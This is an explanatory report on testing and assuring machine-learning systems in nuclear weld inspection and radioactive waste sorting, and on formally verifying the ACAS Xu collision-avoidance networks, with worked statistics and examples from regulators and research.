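The model scores each film and flags those that score above a threshold chosen by the developers, called the operating point. A lower threshold catches more defects but also flags more sound welds. ONR describes this as a trade-off between safety and efficiency, since misses leave defects in place and false alarms cause extra work. ASTM's guide to assisted defect recognition (2021) treats a miss as the more serious error.

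Suppose a lower threshold raised detection from 90% to 98% and false alarms from 5% to 20%. The system would miss two defects instead of ten, and the radiographer would review 2,078 films instead of 585. That is about 190 extra films for each additional defect found, whereas randomly sampling the unflagged films takes more than 900 per defect. With these figures, a licensee with spare radiographer time should lower the threshold before enlarging the sample. The licensee can also use the figures in the ALARP test, by comparing the cost of reading 190 films with the risk from one bad weld.

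The weld developers could not yet make this calculation. According to ONR, they trained and tested their models on images of each defect type, with no "normal" images in either set. A model that flagged every film would find 29 defects out of 29 and meet the 90% target, but it would save no work. A test without defect-free films cannot distinguish that model from a useful one, which is why Parker and colleagues include unflawed sites in their study design. The developers may have used sound areas within the defective images instead, but these would not show how the system handles completely clean films, which are the easiest kind to collect.

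### How inspection bodies get by with few defects

Defects are scarce because nuclear manufacturers make few bad welds. Annis and Gandossi note that realistic artificial cracks can be very expensive, and sometimes impossible, to make. European nuclear operators therefore developed a method that does not rely only on statistics.

The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) publishes the method in its *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026). "Qualification" here means an independent assessment of whether an inspection can do its job. The method combines trials on test pieces with a technical justification, a document that assembles all the other evidence, such as physical reasoning, computer models and experience from real plants. Testers can concentrate on the defects that are hardest to find and then argue from physics that the inspection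 would find the easier ones too. A successful applicant gets a certificate, which the regulator uses as supporting evidence when making its own decision on approval.

Finding hard defects is weaker evidence that a trained model will find easy ones than it is for a person. A large pore changes the film more than a small one, so a person who sees the small one will almost certainly see the large one. A model might not, if its training data contained few large pores. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) recognises this problem. It expects applicants to rely more on experiments than on physical reasoning, and suggests that the worst-case defects for a model may include types that were rare in training. But more experiments require more defects, and the European method was meant to get around a shortage of them.

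ENIQ also recommends that developers freeze the model before qualification and that examiners test it blind, on data the developers have not seen. The training data should include representative non-flaws as well as flaws. ENIQ advises watching the false alarm rate in use, because a rise will probably be the first sign that the model is receiving unfamiliar data. The weld developers would need clean films for this as well, to know what rate is normal.

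ENIQ distinguishes four ways to use a model. The model can act as a second reader after a person has analysed everything, highlight suspicious areas while a person analyses everything, select the areas that a person will look at, or work alone. ENIQ concludes that all four require qualification, since even a second reader's results could influence the person.

The choice between these uses can matter more than a few points of accuracy. Suppose a person and a model each find 90% of defects, and their errors are independent. If both read every film and either can flag a defect, they find 99%. If the person sees only what the model flags and can overrule it, they find 81%. The real gap would probably be smaller, because faint defects are hard for both and a flag helps a person see what is there. Still, the weld proposal is close to the second arrangement. The 2023 pilot put human inspectors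 at around 90%, so replacing a full human reading with a 90% model and a small sample would save time without obviously finding more defects.

### Synthetic defects

Developers can add synthetic defects to a small collection of real ones. One technique takes the signal from a real crack, alters it, and inserts it into a recording of defect-free metal to create what inspectors call a virtual flaw. The summary of *Machine learning for NDT in the Finnish nuclear industry*, a study of non-destructive testing (NDT), describes this kind of data augmentation as the key enabling technology. Researchers also use virtual flaws to test people. *Results of a Virtual Round Robin Study to Estimate Probability of Detection* (2022) reports on an international exercise that used them to estimate how well inspectors find defects in welds between different metals.

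Synthetic defects are more convincing as training data than as test data. A thousand virtual flaws made from five real cracks cover more positions and sizes, but still derive from only those five. A model might also learn to spot traces of the editing. If the test set contains virtual flaws from the same source, the model could score very well and still miss a real crack of a new shape. ENIQ allows simulated data if developers disclose it, and suggests using physical reasoning and further studies to show that it is representative. A cautious assessor would want at least the final test to include real defects that played no part in training.

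### Results so far

Most of the published evidence comes from ultrasonic testing, in which inspectors send sound waves into the metal and study the echoes, so it is better evidence about the general approach than about radiographs. Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues (2019), in *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning*, compared a model with three experienced inspectors on 200 ultrasonic images not used in training. In their earlier work with people, most inspectors could claim 90% detection at 95% confidence for cracks of 1 to 2.5 mm, with fewer than 30 false alarms. The 2019 paper concluded that models had recently reached superhuman performance on flaw detection tasks like these. However, three inspectors are too few to represent the profession, and a comparison on one set of images cannot show how the model or the inspectors would do on a different kind of weld.

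Work for the American nuclear regulator has produced more mixed results. Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, tested a commercial system from the Finnish company Trueflaw at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, using mock-ups of pipe joints between different metals. The system found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, implying 37 out of 40. The 95% bounds ran from 81% to 99%, so the result does not establish 90% detection. With three misses, the simple pass-fail test would need 76 flaws to establish it. More than half of the system's calls were false. A newer version found every flaw but made more false calls, so it may have improved detection partly by becoming less selective.

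These conditions were fairly favourable, since the laboratory collected its data by the same procedure the developers had used for the training data. In a separate experiment, Elen and colleagues trained a model on ultrasonic images of saw cuts in a steel plate and tried it on other specimens. On one pipe section, it found 262 of 270 flaw images, with no false alarms. On another, which contained cracks caused by repeated heating and cooling, it missed all 128 flaw images. Its accuracy there was still 73%, because it correctly labelled the 352 images without flaws. A licensee that read only the accuracy figure would not know that the model had missed every flaw. In a later poster, *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*, Elen lists retraining as a next step, to find out whether models need to be adapted to each site.

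A model has already passed qualification in Sweden. Trueflaw and EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, developed it to examine the places where tubes pass through the lid of a reactor vessel. The Ringhals plant first used it in a qualified inspection in June 2025, according to ASNT's *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*. Without the model, an analyst must review the equivalent of four miles of data per lid, of which perhaps a quarter of an inch needs a closer look, according to EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025). In field trials, the model flagged about 3% of the data.

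The Swedish examiners required the model to find every flaw in a blind test before human analysts took their part of the test. The analysts could see all the data, not just the flagged areas, and everyone passed. EPRI Journal does not report how many flaws the test contained, so readers cannot convert the 100% score into a detection rate. EPRI also has an interest in the system's success. But the plant had a frozen model, an independent examiner and physical test pieces, none of which the British trial required.

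During the first inspection at Ringhals, the analysts distrusted the model and checked all the data themselves. After several days they were confident that it was missing nothing, and in the next outage the plant relied on it from the start. Checking everything was sensible, but a few days without a miss is weak evidence when real flaws are so rare. The plant could learn more by hiding virtual flaws in its own inspection data. If the model found 29 out of 29 suitably varied ones, that would be some evidence of how well it performs on the plant's own signals.

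## Sorting radioactive waste: when plant conditions differ from the training data

In one of the ultrasonic experiments, a model found almost every flaw image from one pipe section and none from another. Models that handle radioactive waste could fail in the same way, because the contents of one old store can look quite different from those of the next. The waste proposal in ONR's sandbox trial contained two such systems.

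One system estimates how runny a sludge is. A camera films drops of sludge, a neural network traces each drop's outline, and established algorithms infer the sludge's strength from how the outline changes. The system then advises staff how far to fill a storage skip, and they make the final decision. According to ONR, the developers have not yet created the training data, and will probably use a test rig to drop materials with known properties to do so.

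The University of Leeds' *Easing the pressure on nuclear waste* explains that runniness matters because corroding fuel casings in some of Sellafield's sludge give off hydrogen. If the gas is trapped, it could escape suddenly and form a flammable mixture. Bubbles rise easily through soupy sludge, and gas escapes from nearly solid sludge through cracks. It was unclear how gas would escape from sludge in between until X-ray images showed strings of tiny connected bubbles. Sellafield could fill every box as if it held the worst-case sludge, but it would probably need significantly more boxes, each costing tens of thousands of pounds.

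The other system uses a camera to pick out particular waste items, a job that people now do by eye. It detects about 80% of them, and a separate gamma detector that doesn't use AI then checks the radioactivity of the items it picked. The current process of human inspection and gamma checks has had no misconsignments, meaning items sent down the wrong waste route. The developers want to sort faster and keep that record.

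### Four ways for conditions to change

Once a model is in use, the inputs may look different from the training data, new kinds of item may appear, the proportions of each kind may change, or items that look the same as before may need a different label.

| Change | Sludge example | Sorting example | Can unlabelled images reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs look different | A splashed lens blurs the outline | A new lamp casts shadows | Usually |
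| New kinds of item | Debris in the drop | A tool absent from the training images | Sometimes |
| Different proportions | More sludge of medium strength | A vault containing more metal | Sometimes, through the counts |
| Same appearance, different answer | Denser sludge | A clean-looking pipe, contaminated inside | No |

*OODBench* (2026) distinguishes covariate shift, where inputs change but labels do not, from semantic shift, where new classes appear. Covariate shift can be severe even when a person would barely notice it. *SPARC* (2026) cites a model for finding faulty products that scored 99.1% on a standard benchmark and 71.0% on one with changed backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints. The benchmarks also contain different products and defects, so lighting and viewpoint do not explain the whole gap. However, tests within the second benchmark found substantially lower scores when only the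 viewpoint changed.

A change in the mix of items can lower a model's score even if the model treats each item as before. Suppose the sludge system is right about 95% of runny drops, 60% of medium ones and 85% of stiff ones. A rig test with equal numbers of each gives a score of 80%. If 80% of the plant's sludge is medium and the rest is split evenly, the score falls to 66%. A licensee that reports results for each kind of sludge can correct for this by calculation if it knows the plant's mix. Adelard notes that test data should represent the items of concern, and may need different proportions from the training data.

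A change in how a material's appearance relates to its properties is harder to deal with. How much a drop flattens depends roughly on its strength relative to its weight. If the rig materials weigh 1.2 tonnes per cubic metre and the sludge weighs 1.8, a sludge drop that flattens exactly like a rig drop is about 50% stronger. Unless the algorithm corrects for density, it will give the wrong strength even when the network traces the outline perfectly. Testing the AI component alone would not reveal this problem.

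### What a rig score measures

Developers often split their data at random into training and test sets. If all the videos come from one rig, both sets share the same camera, lamp and buckets of material, so the test score estimates performance on more drops from that rig. *Robotic Waste Sorter with Agile Manipulation and Quickly Trainable Detector* (2021) describes a rig that photographed and labelled cans and bottles automatically. Its developers could not use the images directly to train a detector for the sorting line, because objects looked different there.

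Public datasets from several household recycling plants give a better idea of how much performance can fall. *WasteBench* (Bekhouche, Zidi and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors across six datasets, three of them from conveyors at different plants. Two detectors were trained on data that included two of the plants, then tested on the third. They had to find each item and name its material, and were scored on a measure that rewards finding items and penalises false alarms. They kept between 15% and 61% of the score they reached when trained on data from the third plant. Part of the loss was due to labelling, because some datasets leave background waste unlabelled and so count a correct detection as a mistake.

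The plants also receive different waste. *SortWaste* (2026), which covers a single Portuguese plant, lists collection schemes, local habits, processing and season as reasons waste may look different elsewhere. In *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026), the accuracy of pretrained models fell by 15 to 22 percentage points on images from Dhaka, and no model recognised mango peel.

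Bekhouche and colleagues found that retraining on 100 labelled images from the new dataset recovered 77% to 93% of the original performance. However, they also used the new dataset's whole validation set, between 94 and 780 further labelled images, to choose the best version of each model. A licensee planning on only 100 images would therefore underestimate the work, and would still need separate images for testing.

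The sludge system's developers could make their rig test more informative by excluding every sample of some materials from training, then testing on those materials with a different lamp and camera. This would show how the system performs on unfamiliar materials, but only measurements on real sludge can show how well any rig material imitates it.

### Three drops are not always three chances

The preliminary target for the sludge system is to characterise at least two drops correctly in every set of three. If the system reads each drop correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance of getting at least two right is:

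p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.8, this is 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, so about one set in ten would miss the target. To get at least two right in 99% of sets, the system would have to read about 94% of individual drops correctly.

Now suppose that every error comes from splashes on the lens, and that a splash spoils all three drops in a set. The system gets all three right 80% of the time and all three wrong 20% of the time, so a majority vote is no more accurate than a single reading. Voting can also be less accurate than a single reading. If a fault cuts the accuracy for each drop to 30%, and the remaining errors are independent, the majority is right only 22% of the time.

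Developers can make errors less correlated by filming from two angles under separate lamps, or by taking drops from different parts of the sludge. ONR describes a similar suggestion from its 2023 pilot, that combining several data streams makes the output less sensitive to a small change in any one of them. But a second camera would not correct the density error, which affects every view of every drop.

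How the system combines its three strength estimates also matters. If two of them fall within the allowed error, the median (the middle value) of all three must too, but a single very inaccurate estimate can pull the average outside it.

### When a second check helps

An assessor of the sorting system needs to know where an item goes if the camera misses it. If all waste starts on the intermediate-level route and the camera picks out items for the cheaper low-level route, a missed item takes up expensive storage but does no other harm. The gamma check catches items the camera should not have picked. In this arrangement, there can be no dangerous misconsignments even if the camera finds only 80% of the items it should pick out.

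That would be a natural extension of present practice. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), the public body in charge of cleaning up Britain's older nuclear sites, says operators now classify all mixed waste as intermediate-level or plutonium-contaminated because sorting it by hand is complex and hazardous.

If the camera instead picks intermediate-level items out of a low-level stream, every item it misses goes the wrong way. A gamma detector that checks only what the camera picked will never see those items, so it has to scan everything left behind as well. Even then, its value depends on whether it fails on the same items as the camera:

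P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(gamma detector misses, given that the camera missed)

Suppose 1,000 intermediate-level items pass through. The camera misses 200, and the gamma detector, tested by itself, misses 50.

| How the failures overlap | Share of the camera's misses that the gamma detector also misses | Items missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 10 |
| Some shared causes | 15% | 30 |
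| The camera also missed every item the gamma detector missed | 25% | 50 |

The separate test results are the same in every row, so they cannot show which row applies. A camera and a gamma detector work on different physical principles, which is a good reason to expect few shared failures. But a steel plate on top of an item hides it from the camera and also absorbs some of its gamma rays. The licensee should therefore test the gamma detector on the kinds of item the camera tends to miss.

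At Sellafield, a second check failed for the same reason as the first, in a system without any AI. The Court of Appeal's *R v Sellafield Limited* (2014) describes how, from 2009, bags of supposedly non-radioactive waste passed through two monitors in series. Each monitor had one detector head for dose rates up to 20 microsieverts per hour and another for higher rates. In both monitors, the software multiplied the higher-range head's reading by zero, so both could register a bag above 20 microsieverts per hour as harmless.

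Five of about 5,000 bags were above the limit. Four of them, including one of intermediate-level waste, went to an ordinary landfill. Staff had not tested the high-range heads during trials, and nobody had compared the monitors' results with earlier handheld readings. Staff found the fault by chance, when a bag used in a training exercise registered as non-radioactive. A test with ordinary bags would have shown no errors, because only about one bag in a thousand could expose the fault.

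The bags caused no harm, and Sellafield retrieved them, according to ONR's *Sellafield fined after incorrect disposal of radioactive waste* (2013). The company was fined £700,000. For about five months, its records had shown no misplaced bags. An assessor should therefore ask how anyone would have discovered an error in the manual process before accepting that process's clean record as the standard for the new sorting system to match.

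### Noticing a change during use

Engineers can detect distribution shift during operation in three main ways: scoring how unfamiliar each input is, tracking statistics over many inputs, and checking some outputs against the correct answers.

An out-of-distribution score estimates how much an input differs from the training data. The simplest method uses the probability the model assigns to its most probable answer and treats a low value as a warning. Other methods compare the network's internal calculations for a new image with those for its training images. If the score passes a threshold, the system can send the item to a person.

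In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 22 such methods on images from a prototype industrial sorting machine. They trained models that classified foods with 93% to 96% accuracy, then gave them unfamiliar inputs. The table compares the best method, GRAM, with the simplest one, showing the share of unfamiliar inputs that passed as familiar when the threshold was set to accept 99% of familiar items.

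| Unfamiliar input | Passed by GRAM | Passed by the simplest method |
|---|---|---|
| Foods not used in training | 54.6% | 87.8% |
| Non-food items, such as glass and stones | 36.9% | 82.5% |
| Simulated camera faults and corrupted images | 2.4% | 79.7% |
| Photographs unrelated to sorting | 0.0% | 75.8% |

GRAM could help detect a broken camera, but it is poor at rejecting unfamiliar objects, including some that nobody would confuse with good items. Even with a stricter threshold, which rejected 5% of good items instead of 1%, one almond sorter accepted 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts. A commonly reported summary score hides this weakness. GRAM had a 94% chance of ranking a random non-food item as stranger than a random good one, yet it let through more than a third of the non-food items.

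Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) point out in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* that a familiar image can also produce a wrong answer. Their monitor tries to predict directly when a detector has missed a person, by comparing the detector's internal features with those of a separate, general-purpose vision model. When the monitor rejected suspect images, the share of people found in the remaining images rose from 64.3% to 84.5%, at a false positive rate of 5%. The detector still missed about one in six people in these remaining images.

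Drift statistics are used to detect a change across many inputs, such as a fall in average brightness or in the number of items picked. For example, if a quarter of the waste items are targets and the camera finds 80% of them without picking anything else, it should pick about 80 items from a batch of 400, with a standard deviation of 8. With a typical limit of three standard deviations, the alarm would go off only if the count fell below 56 or rose above 104. If detection fell to 60%, the camera would pick about 60 items, and the alarm would not go off in roughly three batches out of four. With batches of 1,600 it would nearly always go off, but many more items would pass before it did. The count would also fall if the waste contained fewer targets, so an alarm does not identify what has changed.

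Labelled spot checks compare an output with a trusted measurement. For the sludge system, a person can easily check the traced outline from the video alone. Checking the strength requires a physical sample and may expose someone to radiation, but it is the only one of these methods that would reveal the density problem. For sorting, staff can send through planted items of known radioactivity. One planted bag above 20 microsieverts per hour would have revealed the fault at Sellafield, because the monitors failed on every such bag. Finding a partial loss of detection takes many more planted items.

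### What to put in front of an assessor

The licensee should begin with a written operating domain that staff can apply. For the sludge system, part of it might look like this, with invented limits:

| Condition | Approved limit | How staff notice a breach | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and lighting | The equipment and brightness used in trials | Daily film of a reference object | Clean or realign, then film it again |
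| Density | 1.1 to 1.5 tonnes per cubic metre | Weighed sample from each batch | Measure strength by another method |
| Strength | The range covered by plant trials | Estimates close to either end | Fill for the worst case |
| Origin | The compartments sampled in trials | Transfer records | Treat as a new use |

Developers also need evidence that the test data cover this domain. Four conditions with four settings each make 256 combinations, and testing each with 29 drops, the smallest number that could support a 90% claim under the weld formula, would take 7,424 drops. Developers will probably have to test the conditions one at a time, add the combinations most likely to cause trouble, and explain why the rest should be easier. An assessor should examine that explanation closely, because trained models sometimes fail on cases that look easy.

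Trials in the plant show which conditions the developers failed to anticipate. The NDA plans staged trials of Auto-SAS, a robotic system that will separate low-level from intermediate-level waste at the former Oldbury power station. The first phase runs until August 2027 and will deliver a working system in a non-radioactive setting, followed by a demonstration with radioactive waste. The first phase can safely test gripping, speed and lighting, but not how the sensors perform on real waste with radiation from neighbouring items. The licensee could run a system alongside the existing process, without letting it decide anything, to count its errors before they can affect how waste is sorted.

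The licensee also needs rules for repeating tests. ONR recommends a proportionate assessment of what each change affects, and does not expect full revalidation every time. After cleaning the lens, the licensee might need one reference film, while a new camera would require another set of plant trials. Retraining the network means repeating its outline tests across the whole domain, but measurements of how real sludge deforms would remain valid.

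Moving a system to a new application requires reviewing its safety case again, even if the task sounds the same. The NDA hopes to apply what it learns at Oldbury to other sites, such as Sellafield. General lessons about design and testing can speed up the second project, but developers cannot assume the performance figures will still hold. ONR adds that even the general lessons may apply less well if the new application relies more on the AI.

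### Starting strict and relaxing later

Where a model's reliability is very uncertain, ONR considers it generally prudent to start with stricter controls and remove those that prove unnecessarily burdensome. A sorting line might begin with a gamma scan and a human check of every item. If about 3,000 items were sorted without a misconsignment, the weld formula would support a claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than one in 1,000 items are misconsigned for waste of the same kind.

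Those 3,000 results come from the line with both controls in place, so the licensee also needs a log of which control caught each error. If the human checkers caught 12 items that the gamma scan had passed, the clean final record is a reason to keep the checkers. The case for reducing their work is much stronger if they found the items that staff planted to test them but there were no real errors for them to catch.

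Removing the human check also removes a source of data about errors. A licensee could still have people check a random share of items, keep planting known items in the waste, and set written limits that bring back the full check if exceeded. The full check should also return automatically for waste from a different vault, because the record does not cover that waste.

ONR advises considering from the outset whether the facility can accommodate later changes. These include reinstating controls, since a human inspection station is hard to add to a line built without space for one. ONR also wants early trials to be able to "fail safely", which for waste means being able to correct a wrong decision. Sellafield could retrieve its bags from the landfill, but an item sealed in a container with cement is much harder to recover. In the early months, the licensee could hold sorted waste in temporary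 storage until the spot checks are complete.

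## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving properties of a neural network

Tests of weld and waste models can only sample the inputs those models will receive. For some small networks, engineers can use formal verification to prove that every input in a stated range produces an acceptable output. Researchers often test new verification methods on an experimental set of networks that tell drones how to avoid other aircraft.

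### From a table to 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry a system that warns pilots of nearby traffic and advises them how to avoid it. Engineers are developing a successor, ACAS X, and its version for drones, ACAS Xu, advises only on turns. ACAS Xu looks up the situation in a large table that scores five options, with the lowest score being the best: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A strong turn changes the heading by 3 degrees per second, and a weak turn by 1.5.

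The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values). Each has 300 units in six layers, about 13,000 parameters, and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft.

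The developers of these networks had an advantage over those of the weld and waste models, because the table lists the intended answer for many inputs. But the networks also give advice for inputs between the table's entries. Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. If none had gone wrong, the weld formula would support a claim that the failure rate is below about two per million for encounters of the same kind. That result would not rule out dangerous advice at some untested combination of speed and angle.

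### Stating a property

A property consists of limits on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. Katz and colleagues checked ten. One covers an intruder that is close and almost head-on:

- The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
- The intruder is within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the drone.
- The drone flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

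Under these conditions, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The verification program, or verifier, looks for a counterexample, which is an input that meets all the limits but gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. If the verifier shows that none exists, the property holds for every input within the limits, including those nobody tested.

### A network small enough to check by hand

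The units in these networks are rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs, passes the result on if it is positive, and otherwise outputs zero. Here is an invented network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can each take any value from 0 to 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

The property to prove is that y never falls below −0.3. The simplest method, interval bounds, computes the lowest and highest possible value at each step.

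| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 2 |
| h₁ | 0 | 2 |
| x₁ − x₂ | −1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 0 | 1 |
| y = h₁ − h₂ | 0 − 1 = −1 | 2 − 0 = 2 |

The lower bound of −1 is valid but too loose to prove the property, and it is not a counterexample because no input produces it. For y to equal −1, h₁ would have to be 0, which requires x₁ = 0, and h₂ would have to be 1, which requires x₁ = 1. Interval arithmetic includes this impossible case because it does not track that both units depend on the same input.

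One remedy is to divide each input's range into smaller ones. Halving both ranges gives four boxes, and the worst lower bound among them is −0.5. Quartering both ranges gives 16 boxes and a worst lower bound of −0.25, which proves the property. For five inputs, quartering each range gives 1,024 boxes, which is still manageable. For an image with 10,000 pixels, even halving each range would give 2 to the power of 10,000 boxes.

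A better method describes each bound as a straight-line function of the inputs. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₂ can be at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Substituting this gives:

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5

The right-hand side is never below −0.5. This is tighter than −1, but still not tight enough.

The property is easy to prove if the verifier handles the two states of h₂ separately. If h₂ is off, then y = h₁, which cannot be negative. If h₂ is on, then y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which cannot be negative either. So one split proves that y is never negative, which is more than the property requires.

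### How Reluplex searches

Splitting every unit is hopeless for a network with 300 of them, because they have 2 to the power of 300 combinations of states, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Their program, Reluplex, splits only when it has to:

1. It writes the network's weighted sums as linear equations, and the property's violation as limits on the inputs and outputs.
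2. It gives every quantity a trial value of zero, then adjusts any value that lies outside its limits, using the simplex method, a standard technique for linear problems.
3. It looks for a ReLU whose output does not match its input, and changes one of the two. If this pushes something else outside its limits, it goes back to step 2.
4. If the same ReLU keeps needing repair (five times, in the published tests), it splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case.
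5. It stops with a counterexample if all the values fit together, or with a proof if every case leads to a contradiction.

In the small network, Reluplex would look for an input that makes y equal −0.3 or less. Starting with everything at zero, it could raise h₂ to 0.3, which brings y to −0.3. To match this, x₁ − x₂ must also be 0.3, so it raises x₁ to 0.3. But now x₁ + x₂ is 0.3 as well, so h₁ must rise to 0.3, and y returns to 0. More repairs of this kind do not help, so Reluplex eventually splits on h₂ and finds a contradiction in both cases.

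Reluplex also tightens the bounds as it runs. If a unit's input can no longer be negative, for example, the unit must be on and needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough for the bounds to fix the state of all the others.

The table shows five of the ten properties.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is far away and much slower, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a set value | 45 | Proved for 41; timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
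| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1; counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is close and head-on, "clear of conflict" is not the best option | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

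The counterexample in the last row was an input for which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown such a discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. They would then have to repeat the proofs, because a proof applies only to the exact parameters the verifier checked.

### What current tools can settle

Verification has become much faster since 2017. Developers compare their tools in a yearly competition, where each problem has a time limit. α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at American universities, won in both 2025 and 2026, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). Like the other leading tools, α,β-CROWN combines straight-line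 bounds with splitting and does many of the calculations in parallel on graphics processors.

In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, including the one about strong turns that Reluplex had failed to solve. For the first property in the table above, Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours per proof, while the French tool PyRAT took less than three seconds per network, not counting start-up time. Part of this speedup comes from better hardware.

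Tools can now also prove some properties of much larger networks that classify images. Most of these are local robustness properties, which means that small changes to one particular input do not change the answer. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if:

for every x′ in which no value differs from x by more than δ, label(x′) = label(x)

Researchers used Reluplex to test five inputs on one ACAS Xu network. For the first, Reluplex found a change of at most 0.05 that altered the advice, and proved that no change of up to 0.025 would. For another input, the proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1, because more units can switch on or off within the larger range.

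The next table gives the results of α,β-CROWN on some of the image problems from 2026.

| Network | Condition to check | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier with 138 million parameters | Label survives changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 | 18 of 18, all proofs |
| Small object detector, for images of 52 by 52 pixels | At least one box still identifies the object | 66 of 72, all proofs |
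| Two classifiers with 100 categories | Label survives small changes to every pixel | 160 of 200, including 33 counterexamples |
| Traffic sign classifiers | Label survives changes of various sizes | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |

These figures do not show how often verification would succeed on an arbitrary network, because people who submit problems often remove those that are too easy. But the first row shows that the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Difficulty depends heavily on the size of the permitted change and on how the developers trained the network.

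Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One entry in Ladner and colleagues' report describes networks that classify small colour photographs into ten categories. A network trained to withstand changes of 2 brightness levels out of 255 classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that it would still give the correct label after such changes for 66.0% of them. For changes of 8 levels, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

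### Trusting the verifier

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claimed proof is harder to check, and verifiers have bugs like other software. In 2026, the organisers penalised NeuralSAT, which came fourth, for 94 answers they judged wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN received one such penalty. Vibecheck, which came second, received none, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

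The results for one group of image classifiers show how hard it can be to tell whether a reported proof is correct. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported only 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT's proofs may all be correct. However, the people who submitted these problems had removed most of those with known counterexamples, which makes false proofs hard to detect. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other problems.

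Rounding is another source of error. Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and Katz and colleagues state that their checks on rounding did not guarantee correct results. The computer on the aircraft may also round differently from the one that ran the verifier. An assessor could ask for the same result from two independently written tools, and for a safety margin larger than any plausible rounding error. Better still, the verifier could produce a proof that a much simpler program could check. Ladner and colleagues mention requiring such proofs in the competition as a long-term goal.

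### What a proof leaves open

Engineers can prove a property that isn't the one they need. In the head-on case, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they would meet in less than a second. At the lowest speed covered, a drone that began a strong turn immediately would move only about 22 feet sideways in that time. The proof shows that the networks do not classify this situation as clear, but not that they warn early enough to be useful. Proving that would require further properties covering greater distances.

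Conversely, a network can break a property that was too strict. Reluplex found counterexamples for 35 of the 36 networks that were supposed never to rank "clear of conflict" last for a distant intruder. The engineers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. They may well have been right, but an assessor should ask for the reasons whenever somebody relaxes a requirement after seeing a model fail it.

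Katz and colleagues also excluded three networks from their check of the head-on property. These networks apply when there has been no previous alert and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least 60 seconds. The exclusion is reasonable, since an aircraft at a different height may need no response yet. But the competition includes these three networks, and its tools find counterexamples for them, so a summary saying that the networks "never report a close head-on aircraft as clear" would be false.

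A proof also applies to the numbers that reach the network, which may differ from the real positions of the aircraft. If the distance sensor can be wrong by up to 50 feet, a proof for true distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet has to cover readings from 1,450 to 1,850. Engineers can widen the limits this way for any error whose size they know, but not for an intruder that the sensors fail to detect, because the network then receives no input to which the property could apply.

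Proofs about single pieces of advice also don't show that the aircraft will avoid each other. A drone receives new advice repeatedly as it moves, and it could alternate between left and right even if each piece of advice were acceptable on its own. To prove that a whole encounter ends safely, engineers also need a model of how both aircraft fly and how quickly the drone responds. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with earlier work of this kind on the lookup table.

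### Why nobody can prove that a camera misses no pedestrians

The head-on property is easy to write down because the network's inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed. To prove that a camera system never misses a pedestrian, engineers would need limits on pixel values that cover every image that shows one.

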